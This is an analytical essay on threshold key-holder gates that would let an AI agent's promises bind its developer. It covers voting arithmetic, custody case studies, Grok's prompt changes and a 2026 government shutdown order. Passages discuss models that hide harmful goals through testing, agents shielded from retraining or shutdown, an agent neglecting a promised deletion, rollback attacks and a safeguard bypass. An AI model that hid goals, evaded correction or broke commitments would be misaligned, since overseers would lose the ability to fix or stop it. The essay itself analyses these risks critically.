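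Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins serious work. If that work began in December 2026, the new chips would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Modified network cards could be ready in two to four years if they prove easy to integrate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for the ability to pause AI development worldwide, calls the guarantee processors conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel.

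US legislators have focused on chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, but not to check approvals for particular models.

### Backdoors

NVIDIA opposes controls of this kind. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that NVIDIA's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, and that adding them would help hackers. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that let officials decrypt communications and turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

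Anyone who could forge or withhold licences could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. Proponents suggest several safeguards. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design to be public, and Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing that design with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. With a k-of-n rule, someone who stole one key could not issue licences.

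These measures address the objection about secrecy better than the one about fragility. A public, well-audited mechanism can still contain a mistake, and every chip of the same design would share it. Reber's point about phones partly supports the developer's gate, which the owner would choose for itself. But the gate only works if the owner cannot later reverse that choice, which is the feature Reber objects to.

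### Sovereignty

Most countries import their AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 percent. Ansari expects importing states to resist chips that a foreign government could disable. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent but cannot switch off their reactors.

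Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several governments. They also propose a baseline of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters, that nobody could revoke. They concede that states might still see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty. Gomes nevertheless favours hardware checks under an international body, arguing that restricting access to AI models leads people to use them where nobody supervises.

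A developer that restricts only its own chips raises fewer of these problems. But once the mechanism is in the hardware, a government could demand a place among the key holders, or a key of its own.

### Chips outside the scheme

This applies only to chips with the new hardware. Older chips will remain in use for years, and some will be beyond anyone's supervision. Gomes describes a smuggling network that the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025. It had moved at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, or more than 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

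Petrie and colleagues accept that their scheme could govern only the most computationally demanding AI work, and they would supplement it with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and monitoring of chip factories. This is a reasonable answer to a secret frontier training run, because such a run needs an enormous number of chips and is hard to hide. But overriding the tender agent might take only a few dozen chips, which the developer probably already owns.

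The best way to keep a developer from running frontier models on its old machines is to never let the weights leave the governed chips unencrypted. This works only for a model that has been kept on such chips since the first step of training.

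## Choosing the key holders and how many must agree

Even a tamper-proof chip will run whatever k key holders sign, so a gate is only as reliable as its holders. They can fail in two ways. In a wrongful approval, at least k of them approve a change they should have refused, such as one that teaches the tender agent to leak bids. In a lockout, so many are ill, bankrupt, careless with their shares or stubborn that even a good repair cannot go ahead. Raising k makes wrongful approvals rarer and lockouts more common.

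### The arithmetic of k

Suppose that there are five holders. For any one request, each has a 10 percent chance of being corruptible, which covers being fooled as well as being bribed or threatened, and a 10 percent chance of being unavailable. Suppose also that they fail independently of one another. If p is the chance that one holder fails, the chance that at least j of n holders fail is

P(at least j fail) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = j to n

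where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. A wrongful approval takes k corruptible holders. A lockout takes n − k + 1 unavailable ones, because that leaves only k − 1. For a 3-of-5 gate, both failures take three holders:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
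| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10 percent is only an illustration, and the results are very sensitive to it. At 5 percent, the two 3-of-5 figures fall to 0.12 percent, and at 20 percent they rise to 5.8 percent. With the rate kept at 10 percent, a 5-of-9 gate lowers both figures to 0.09 percent, provided the four new holders are as reliable as the first five.

A wrongful decryption is worse than a lockout because it is permanent. A lockout is permanent only if the holders have lost their shares; otherwise it may end as soon as an absent holder returns. A 3-of-5 gate that needed an approval every week would have a 36 percent chance of at least one temporary lockout in a year, which a developer could probably tolerate.

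### The developer's own shares

The tender agent's 3-of-5 gate is much weaker than it appears in the table, because the developer holds two of the five shares. The developer needs to win over only one of the three outsiders to override its agent, and the chance that at least one is corruptible is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. Under a 4-of-5 rule it would need two of them, and the chance that at least two are corruptible is 2.8 percent.

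A higher threshold can create a new weakness when the holders generate the key. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of the trustees who hold decryption keys for electronic elections, describes the attack. Each holder publishes a number, and the product of all the numbers is the public key. A dishonest holder waits until the others have published their numbers, then picks a private key of its own, divides the matching public key by the product of their numbers, and publishes the result as its own number. The product of all the numbers is then the public key it chose. The dishonest holder can also invent pieces that pass Feldman's check, as long as fewer than k honest holders are checking, where k is the threshold.

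The three outsiders in the 3-of-5 gate are enough to prevent a developer with two shares from learning the whole private key, but in a 4-of-5 gate they are not. The usual remedies are to make every holder either commit to its numbers before anyone reveals theirs or prove that it knows the exponents behind them.

A better arrangement is to leave the developer out of the threshold count and split the data key into two halves, both required. The developer would keep one half, and five outside holders would hold the other under a 3-of-5 rule. The table's figures would then apply, and neither the developer nor the outsiders could open the weights alone.

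### Holders who fail together

The table also assumes that the holders fail independently. Suppose instead that one superior can command all five, and that there is a 25 percent chance of the superior ordering a wrongful approval. For a 3-of-5 gate, the total chance of a wrongful approval is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.0086 ≈ 26%

Requiring all five signatures would only bring it down to 25 percent. Five holders with one boss are really one holder.

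In March 2022, thieves exploited a less obvious connection between key holders at Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals from its "bridge", which held users' cryptocurrency, needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four validators, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO for help with a surge of users in November 2021, and Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

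Ronin's *Back to Building*, published after the investigation, traces the theft to one Sky Mavis employee whom the attackers deceived. Through that employee, they got into the company's network, reached its four validators, and used the forgotten permission to get the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, together worth roughly $600 million at the time. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw funds.

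If nine validators each had an independent 10 percent chance of being corruptible, the bridge would have a 0.09 percent chance of wrongly approving a withdrawal. If one company held four of the keys, and those four would all be compromised together or not at all, the chance would be 4.1 percent. The forgotten permission raises it to 10 percent, the same as the chance that the company fails.

Ronin had chosen a threshold of five signatures because some validators kept falling behind the network. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight. If each validator were unavailable 10 percent of the time, an 8-of-9 rule would cause a lockout 23 percent of the time. Ronin also set out to add many more validators, which is the better remedy if different organisations run them.

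The tender agent's holders could easily make the same mistake. In a busy month, the auditing firm might let one of the developer's engineers operate its signing machine and then forget to change the password. Holders should therefore check for connections regularly, not only when they set up the gate. They should count the shares held by each group that could fail together because its members have the same employer, funder, country or (as at Bybit) web page. A group with k shares can approve anything, and a group with n − k + 1 can block everything. In a 3-of-5 gate both numbers are three, so no group should have more than two shares.

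### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

In November 2025, the international association of cryptology researchers had to void its election of officers and run it again because one trustee irretrievably lost their part of the decryption key (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and the voting system, Helios, needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so nobody could count the votes.

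At the table's rate of 10 percent per key holder, a 3-of-3 rule causes a lockout 27 percent of the time. IACR decided to switch to 2-of-3, which reduces this to 2.8 percent but raises the chance of wrongful approval from 0.1 to 2.8 percent. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out.

Benaloh and colleagues had described this weakness the year before, pointing out that Helios's method is even more fragile than a single key because losing any one part makes decryption impossible. But the program that generates the keys is only about a dozen lines long, so an expert can check it on the spot. Three trustees sitting around a table can fix the weakness by each giving a copy of their key to the person on their left, so that any two of them have all three keys.

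The same paper describes a temptation that is probably more dangerous for a developer than the lockout itself. If a volunteer loses a key, people will mostly blame the organiser, so the organiser has a strong incentive to keep copies of all the keys, even with no intention of reading anyone's vote. A developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars has a far stronger incentive, because repeating the training costs much more than rerunning an association's vote. But with those copies, the developer could override its agent whenever it liked. An overly strict threshold may therefore encourage the developer to cheat by keeping copies, even if it only wants to avoid a lockout.

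### The keepers of the internet's root key

Outsiders have helped guard the root key of the domain name system since 2010. The system is the directory that turns names such as example.org into network addresses, and the root key is the starting point for checking its signatures. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps the key in hardware security modules in California and Virginia.

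IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, sets two thresholds in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). Turning on a module at either site takes three of that site's seven "crypto officers", who use smartcards. The policy prints the PIN for every card, 11223344, so the protection comes from controlling access to the cards. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven other people, who each hold a share of it. Nobody affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, which also helps sign the root, may do either job.

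The recovery holders also have to prove every year that they still have their shares. This precaution takes little effort and is very effective. Suppose that each of five holders has a 2 percent chance of losing its share in any year. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that at least three shares are gone is 0.76 percent. If the holders check every year and restore any lost shares, the chance over the same period falls to about 0.04 percent. In a scheme for model weights, a holder could prove remotely that it still has its share, using the kind of proof that accompanies a partial decryption.

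Key holders also leave over time. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current holders from 17 countries, plus 12 people in reserve. Only four of the 21 have served since 2010.

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes two emergencies that strained this arrangement that year, from the viewpoint of the executive in charge. In February, the lock on a safe in California jammed the day before a signing ceremony, and a locksmith needed about 20 hours to drill it open. Staff worried that the visiting officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

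The pandemic was a harder test because the officers lived all over the world and all had to travel. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) reported at the end of March that some had withdrawn because of personal reasons or government or company restrictions, and others could not get flights. Davies was not confident of reaching the normal quorum. If seven officers each had an independent 10 percent chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would be available only about once in 5,700 ceremonies, but the pandemic could keep several away at once. Spreading the holders around the world protects against collusion, but Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of recovery.

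Four of the seven officers each sent their credentials to a different ICANN employee in Los Angeles, then took part by video. ICANN said only seven people would be in the secure facility. They would produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that nobody would have to meet again that year. When the idea first came up on a mailing list, Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the officers present would destroy confidence in the whole model.

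The decision seems reasonable for the root key, because its controls are designed mainly to prevent undetected use and ICANN can replace a key that somebody has misused. But if the holders of a weights gate gave k credentials to the developer's staff, the developer could decrypt the weights and keep a copy that would stay usable after the key was replaced. Holders should therefore refuse to lend their shares, even in an emergency. They would rarely need to lend them, because threshold decryption works over the internet. However, if five holders ran their machines with one cloud provider, they could all go offline at the same time.

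Replacing a widely trusted key is slow even when everything goes well. The newest DNS root key became public in January 2025 but did not take over until 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that some systems were affected. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. A developer with approval keys on thousands of servers should expect a similar overlap between old and new keys.

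### Who could hold a share

Who should hold the key shares depends on what the approval requirement is for. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo and colleagues, 2020) studies how people use secret sharing in practice, and compares two hypothetical cases in which three journalists split a key so that any two of them can recover it. In the first, they fear that somebody will suppress their files, so they send the shares by message, which makes it easy to recover the key from anywhere. In the second, they fear a leak, so they meet in person, use a computer that has never been online and carry their shares with them. Both groups use the same mathematics, but the first group's way of handling shares would be far too risky for the second.

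A holder's loyalty can also change. In the first case, one journalist loses his share, and the files can be recovered only because a colleague who has left the organisation is still on good terms with it. Kacsmar and colleagues therefore treat a trusted participant as a potential future adversary. They also rank adversaries by power, with governments at the top because they can use the law as well as money and computers.

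Outside holders are no use if they don't understand what they are approving. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees rarely have the independence that the theory assumes. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees for a small election, on devices that came with the software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives. The trustees had to unlock the devices with their fingerprints, but they could do little to stop a dishonest administrator. Swiss Post, by contrast, has expert teams and runs its four election keys on four different operating systems, but all the teams seem to answer to Swiss Post. (The Swiss cantons hold further keys, which may add real independence.)

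The candidates for a weights gate have similar weaknesses. The ratings below are rough, and individual holders would vary.

| Holder | Independence from the developer | Competence to judge a change | Exposure to legal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | almost none, since management can dismiss them | high | the same orders as the developer |
| Board | low, since it serves the company | moderate, with staff advice | the same orders as the developer |
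| Auditing firm | moderate, if the developer pays its fees | high, if it employs AI specialists | courts wherever it has offices |
| Regulator | high | uneven, and often slow | political direction from its own government |
| Customer | high, but with its own commercial interests | low without hired experts | courts in its own country |
| Foreign state | very high | high in a few countries | hard for the developer's government to compel |
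| Another AI system | depends on who controls its weights | reads quickly, but judgement is hard to verify | whatever its operator is exposed to |

Staff and board members should not count towards the outside threshold. A customer has the best reason to refuse a harmful change, but the building firm's rivals may be customers of the same agent. A trustee who represents all the customers is a safer key holder than any one of them.

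A regulator is independent of the company, but if the auditing firm and the laboratory are in the same country as the regulator, the government may be able to order both to sign, which would give it control of three shares. A foreign state would be a useful counterweight because it is hard to compel, but it would also have its own reasons to want the weights and could demand favours in return for its signature.

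It is better for an AI system to check the manifest for a human key holder, who then decides, than to hold a key itself. An AI system could read all 400 training examples in minutes and would rarely be unavailable. But whoever controls its weights can change its decisions, so a system from the same developer would give the building firm no added protection against that developer. Five copies of one model are also effectively one holder, because a text that fools one will probably fool them all.

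Benaloh and colleagues propose using a group of machines with protected hardware as key holders. The machines would decrypt whatever the election administrator asked for, but log every decryption and publish signed records for auditors. This suits elections because it would expose an administrator who had peeked at votes. For model weights, a record of a wrongful decryption comes too late, so the machines would also have to check for human approvals before decrypting.

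The 3-of-5 gate's existing outside key holders (an auditing firm, a university laboratory and a clients' trustee) are a sensible start. The two extra places could go to a regulator and a laboratory abroad, with no more than two of the five outsiders in any one country.

### Expiry, extension and veto

Honest, competent holders can still disagree. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, have published the most detailed rules for such cases, in an appendix about governments that jointly control AI chips. The chips would enforce the rules themselves, with the guarantee processors that Petrie and Aarne proposed. In the basic version:

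1. New rules need a signature from every approver. The approvers are a few major states or groups of states.
2. Like a licence, the rules expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks down.
3. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

Requiring unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it also lets the state least worried about AI block any new restriction. The same rule would have the opposite effect in the tender agent's gate, where the holders approve changes to a model rather than restrictions on it, so the most cautious holder could block any change.

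Expiry gives every approver a way to threaten the others. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It could refuse to sign anything and let everyone else's chips lock down. Letting a smaller group extend the current rules is meant to prevent this kind of blackmail.

That power makes secret double signing possible. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after discovering a new danger. One of them, or a few together, could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of their own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that newer rules exist.

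Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but makes blackmail possible again. With three approvers and majority rule, any two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could instead attest which rules they are running and block any return to older ones, but a state might claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in secret. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents, but they leave the details to further research.

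Deadlock would be less worrying if a chip with expired rules fell back on a baseline of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, instead of locking down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early versions. Another option is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. This protects owners from abusive new rules, but prevents the approvers from tightening the rules in response to a new danger.

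The alternative to unanimity is a k-of-n vote, with more votes for some states than for others. Aarne and Petrie doubt that large states would accept this without a veto. A coalition could otherwise pass rules that slowed down the chips or models that one rival mainly used, or try to force a leading AI power to share its technology. They put the number of votes needed for a veto at n − k, which is one too few. In a 3-of-5 vote, a state with two votes cannot stop the other three, so it needs n − k + 1. (For the same reason, the tender agent's developer cannot veto anything with its two shares.)

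### Rules for a single developer

A single developer can simplify these rules, because it isn't negotiating with equals. It paid for the model, so it has a good claim to a veto, and the separate half of the data key provides one. No outside holder needs a veto. A large state can refuse to join an agreement unless it gets a veto, but a university laboratory has no such bargaining power, and giving one small organisation a veto would make it an obvious target for pressure.

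The developer should not choose replacement key holders by itself, because over several years it could fill the group with friendly holders. The remaining holders could choose replacements from a reserve list, like the one IANA keeps.

Expiry and extension are useful in almost their original form. Letting approved version 8 continue for another month breaks no promise to clients, so any two of the five outside holders could be allowed to extend it. At the table's rates, that would fail only 0.05 percent of the time. Changing the agent would still take three. With a multisignature, the servers would just count to two for one kind of document and to three for the other. If even two holders could not be found, the agent could finish its current tenders but accept no new ones, which is a milder fallback than locking down. (Urgent repairs and shutdowns need rules of their own.)

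Low thresholds for extensions make double signing a danger here too. After version 8 fixed a leak, the developer could persuade two holders to extend version 7 on a few servers. But clients can protect themselves better than the chips in the international case can. If every approval must appear in a public log, the building firm's software can look up the latest serial number and refuse to send a bid to a server that attests to an older one.

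The holders also need a rule for unanswered requests. They might promise to answer every request within, say, seven days and to give reasons for a refusal, so that the developer can correct the manifest and ask again. Silence should never count as approval, and the threshold should not drop after a long deadlock, because otherwise the developer could override its agent just by waiting.

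## What the gate adds to an AI agent's promises

The building firm does not need certainty before it sends the tender agent its lowest price. It only needs the chance of an override to be low enough for what is at stake. Suppose that the firm gains 10 if the agent keeps the price secret, and loses 40 if the developer overrides the agent and passes the price to a rival. If p is the chance of an override, the firm can expect

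(1 − p) × 10 − p × 40 = 10 − 50p

This is positive only if p is below 20 percent. In general, someone who gains G from a kept promise and loses L from a broken one should rely on it only if

p < G / (G + L)

A cautious firm would assume that the developer will certainly try to override the agent. Then p is the chance that enough key holders approve. If each outsider has a 10 percent chance of being corruptible, and a shared boss has a 25 percent chance of ordering a wrongful approval, the results are roughly these:

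| Key holders | Rule | Chance of override | Firm's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent outsiders | 3-of-5 | 0.86% | +9.6 |
| Five independent outsiders | 2-of-5 | 8.1% | +6 |
| Five holders with one boss | 3-of-5 | 26% | −3 |
| Five holders with one boss | 5-of-5 | 25% | −2.5 |
| The developer with two shares, three outsiders with one each | 3-of-5 | 27% | −3.5 |

Two signatures from independent organisations are worth more to the firm than five from people who share a boss. A higher k matters once holders are independent and the possible loss is large. If the firm would lose 990 from a leak, the limit falls to 1 percent. A 3-of-5 rule barely meets that limit, while a 4-of-5 rule meets it easily at 0.05 percent.

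These figures are for a single request, and a developer can ask again. If each request had an independent 0.86 percent chance of wrongful approval, 26 requests would have a 20 percent chance of producing at least one. The holders should therefore publish their refusals, so that clients can notice a developer that keeps asking.

Some clients don't need a gate. If the firm thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the developer would try an override, the risk is already below the firm's 20 percent limit. The gate helps clients who have less reason to trust the developer or more to lose.

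The agent can also break a promise without any override. It might promise to delete the bid after the award but never schedule the deletion, even though it has a tool for doing so. *Empty Commitments* counts promises like this separately from impossible ones, because the agent could have kept them. A gate doesn't prevent this failure and may delay the repair.

### What the firm would need to see

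The firm needs evidence that the gate exists and that it covers the model about to receive the bid. To help show that the gate exists, each key holder could publish its own verification key, confirm that it helped generate the divided key and still has its share, and disclose who pays it. The firm should get this information directly from the holders, not from the developer.

For the second, the firm needs an attestation from the machine that will receive its bid. The attestation should cover the loader, the hash of the weights, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and filters, and the manifest's serial number. It should also cover the key the firm uses to encrypt its bid, so that no hidden copy of the agent elsewhere can read the price.

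A public log is not enough by itself, because an entry stating that a certain model gave a certain answer does not prove that this model produced it (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Proving that requires protected hardware or a computationally intensive cryptographic proof. Nobody has a generally effective way to find backdoors, even with access to the weights. A firm that checked everything would know that version 8 was running with the holders' approval, but it would still depend on their judgement that version 8 keeps secrets.

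Allen and colleagues also describe rollback attacks, in which the operator of a protected machine interrupts a program, restores an earlier saved state and gives it different inputs. The developer could save the agent's state, let the agent promise secrecy and receive the encrypted bid, then restore the saved state and feed in the bid again without the conversation containing the promise. In research systems such as ROTE and Narrator, protected programs on several machines jointly keep a counter that shows when a state is outdated. As a simple precaution, the firm could also put the terms of the promise in the same encrypted message as the price.

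### Overrides that leave the weights alone

A developer can override its agent without changing any weights, or by replacing the agent altogether:

| Override | How it could hurt the building firm | What would have to be added to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The agent learns that "partner companies" may see bids | The standing instructions |
| Removed tools | The agent can no longer delete old bids | The list of tools |
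| Added filters | Another program blocks or alters the agent's answers | Every program between the agent and its clients |
| A substituted model | Another model answers under the agent's name | A fresh attestation for each session |
| A retrained successor | The agent retires and its replacement inherits the bids | Encryption that only approved versions can undo |
| Switching the agent off | The agent misses the tender's deadline | Nothing in the gate can force a developer to run a server |

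These alternatives can matter more than the quality of the holders. Suppose that the developer has a 30 percent chance of finding an unguarded route, and otherwise has to ask five independent holders under a 3-of-5 rule. The chance of an override is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.0086 ≈ 31%

and the firm should keep its price to itself. With any chance above about 19 percent that such a route is open, even excellent holders can't bring the total below the firm's limit.

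New instructions are probably the easiest route. A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that its operator places before every conversation. In 2025, changes to the system prompt of the chatbot Grok embarrassed its developer, xAI, three times. In February, Grok briefly withheld results that accused Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for an unapproved change. Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Newsday, 2025).

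The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball and video games. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review, and xAI did not name them. The company promised extra checks and a 24-hour monitoring team, and it started publishing Grok's system prompts.

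PolitiFact reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Grok then produced antisemitic posts. xAI blamed several lines in the prompt, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of them did not appear anywhere in the prompts xAI had published. Publishing instructions therefore doesn't prove which instructions a model is following, though an attestation that covered them could.

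A gate around Grok's weights would have made no difference in these cases. A two-person rule that staff could not bypass might have stopped the first two changes, since xAI said employees made both without approval. Only someone outside the company could have refused the July change.

### The order of June 2026

A government can also override an agent through its developer. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

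The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after their release.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

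The restored service included two more overrides from the table. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic made this change for safety reasons and tells users when it happens, so it is hardly a betrayal. But a client who had agreed to deal only with Fable 5 would sometimes be dealing with another model, even though nobody had changed Fable 5's weights.

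A gate can support a promise not to do something, such as reveal a bid, much better than a promise to deliver something on time. If the tender agent had run on Fable 5, key holders in five countries could have refused to sign a change, but they could not have kept the agent running, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the order and stop its servers. The firm's price would have stayed secret, but the agent would have missed any deadline in those 19 days.

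### An agent with its own accounts

A small experiment in 2024 tried to make an agent's independence visible to outsiders. Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, a research organisation that works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave an agent called TEE_HEE control of its own account on the social network X and its own Ethereum wallet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how a program in protected hardware took over the accounts:

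1. It asked the team for the login to an email account, checked that the account had no recovery options, and replaced the password with one it had just generated.
2. It logged in to X, set another new password and linked the X account to that email address. It then removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions.
3. It obtained an access token so that the agent could post, which it did every 30 minutes.
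4. Immediately after the password change, the chip signed an attestation that included the X username. Anyone could compare its measurement of the program with the published code.

The program also created the wallet's private key and never sent it outside the protected hardware. The agent's control program and memory database ran there too, and the machine had no administrator login.

The lock lasted seven days. After that, the program printed the account credentials in a log, and the team could take back the account or give it to another AI. Anyone who had sent the agent a secret in a direct message would then have had to trust the team not to read it, because whoever has an account's password can usually read its old messages.

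Even during the week, people still controlled a great deal. The team had written the program and chosen its instructions, and it could turn off the single machine that ran the program. X could presumably have suspended the account. Most importantly for promises, the language model ran elsewhere, through OpenRouter, a commercial service that the team simply trusted to run the right model. The experiment showed that a team can lock itself out of an agent's accounts for a fixed time, but the team did not try to lock anyone out of the agent's weights.

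Flashbots' *The MEV Letter* called TEE_HEE "a fully autonomous AI agent", which overstates its autonomy. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with a wallet can pay for things without asking a person each time, but is no harder to shut down, because its operators still control the servers.

### Why a developer might refuse to bind itself

Requiring signatures for changes that would make the agent break its promises can also delay or prevent repairs. Suppose that version 8 turns out to favour any bidder whose documents contain a certain phrase, and that a few dishonest firms have noticed. Every tender is now unfair to some bidders. Before the developer can fix the model, it has to explain an unfamiliar fault to five organisations, wait while they examine its training data, and get three of them to agree.

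A delay of a few days in approving repairs could outweigh the gate's benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance each year of a betrayal that would cost 100 clients 40 each. Preventing it is worth 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 a year. Suppose there is also a 20 percent chance each year of a fault that costs the clients 500 a day in total until someone repairs it. If approval takes seven days, the delay costs 0.20 × 500 × 7 = 700 a year, and the clients would be better off without the gate. If approval takes one day, the delay costs 100 a year and the gate is worth having. A developer should make this comparison before giving anyone a veto.

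Real repairs can be urgent. xAI was able to correct Grok's instructions on the same day as the unauthorised change in May 2025 because it needed nobody else's permission. If outside holders had controlled the instructions, they might have prevented the incident, but if the change had got past them, Grok would have kept following the altered instructions until enough holders could respond. Similarly, if a gate had covered filters, three reluctant holders could have blocked Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 and kept the model off after the government was satisfied.

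The danger is greater if the model has harmful goals but behaved well in tests, because a rule that kept its developer from retraining it would keep those goals in place. Clients who asked for the rule would not know they were protecting harmful goals, and the key holders might not know either, because backdoors are so hard to find. Such a model could also make so many promises that almost any correction would break one of them.

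In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI systems could soon earn enough money to sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. If outsiders' vetoes also protected such an agent from retraining, people would lose the two usual ways to deal with a faulty system, fixing it and turning it off.

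Anthropic objected to the June order but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A gate that prevented a lawful shutdown would be incompatible with that position.

These objections seem decisive against any gate that stops people from switching an agent off, and they are strong against holders who respond slowly and against permanent vetoes. They are weaker against a promise to keep one price secret for two weeks, because the agent can stay off while the holders consider a repair.

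### One key to stop, three to change

Stopping an agent should require fewer signatures than changing it, because a stop can usually be reversed, while a changed agent could leak a price, which cannot be undone. The developer can always turn off its own servers. Each of the five outside holders could also have the power to stop the agent, though a change would still need three of them. If any one holder signed a stop order, a server would halt the model and erase the data key from memory. It would restart only with the same approved weights, instructions and filters, so that the developer could not use a stop to replace version 8.

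The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. The service that signs the agent's transactions is one suitable place for it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services such as Turnkey, which hold an agent's signing keys in protected hardware and check each transaction against spending caps, rate limits and a list of permitted recipients. The agent never has the keys, so the service can prevent payments by refusing to sign. This doesn't change the weights, but the agent can still communicate, so an agent that is leaking information has to be stopped entirely.

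Letting any one holder stop the agent makes it less dependable. The chance that at least one of five holders is corruptible is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, so a rival that wanted to disrupt the tender might well find someone to help. To limit this, a single holder's stop could lapse after 72 hours unless a second holder confirmed it. A longer wrongful stop would then need at least two corruptible holders, a chance of 8.1 percent. In a real emergency, the developer could keep the agent off even if no second holder answered.

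The developer gives up the credibility of promises to finish work on time. This may be acceptable, because a delay usually does less harm than a leak. If the firm gains 10 from a punctual decision and loses 5 from a late one, it can tolerate a 67 percent chance of delay.

### Notice periods and expiry dates

Replacing the veto with a waiting period would also keep repairs possible. The developer could make any change after announcing it publicly and waiting, say, 30 days. Three holders could shorten the wait for an urgent repair, but nobody could block a change forever.

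A firm whose tender closes in two weeks would be as safe as under a veto, provided that the agent deletes the bid soon afterwards. A firm that needs five years of secrecy would be much worse off, because 30 days' warning would not let it take back a price it had already revealed. It would need the right to have its data deleted before the change took effect. For any promise that lasts longer than the notice period, the firm would again have to rely on the developer's restraint.

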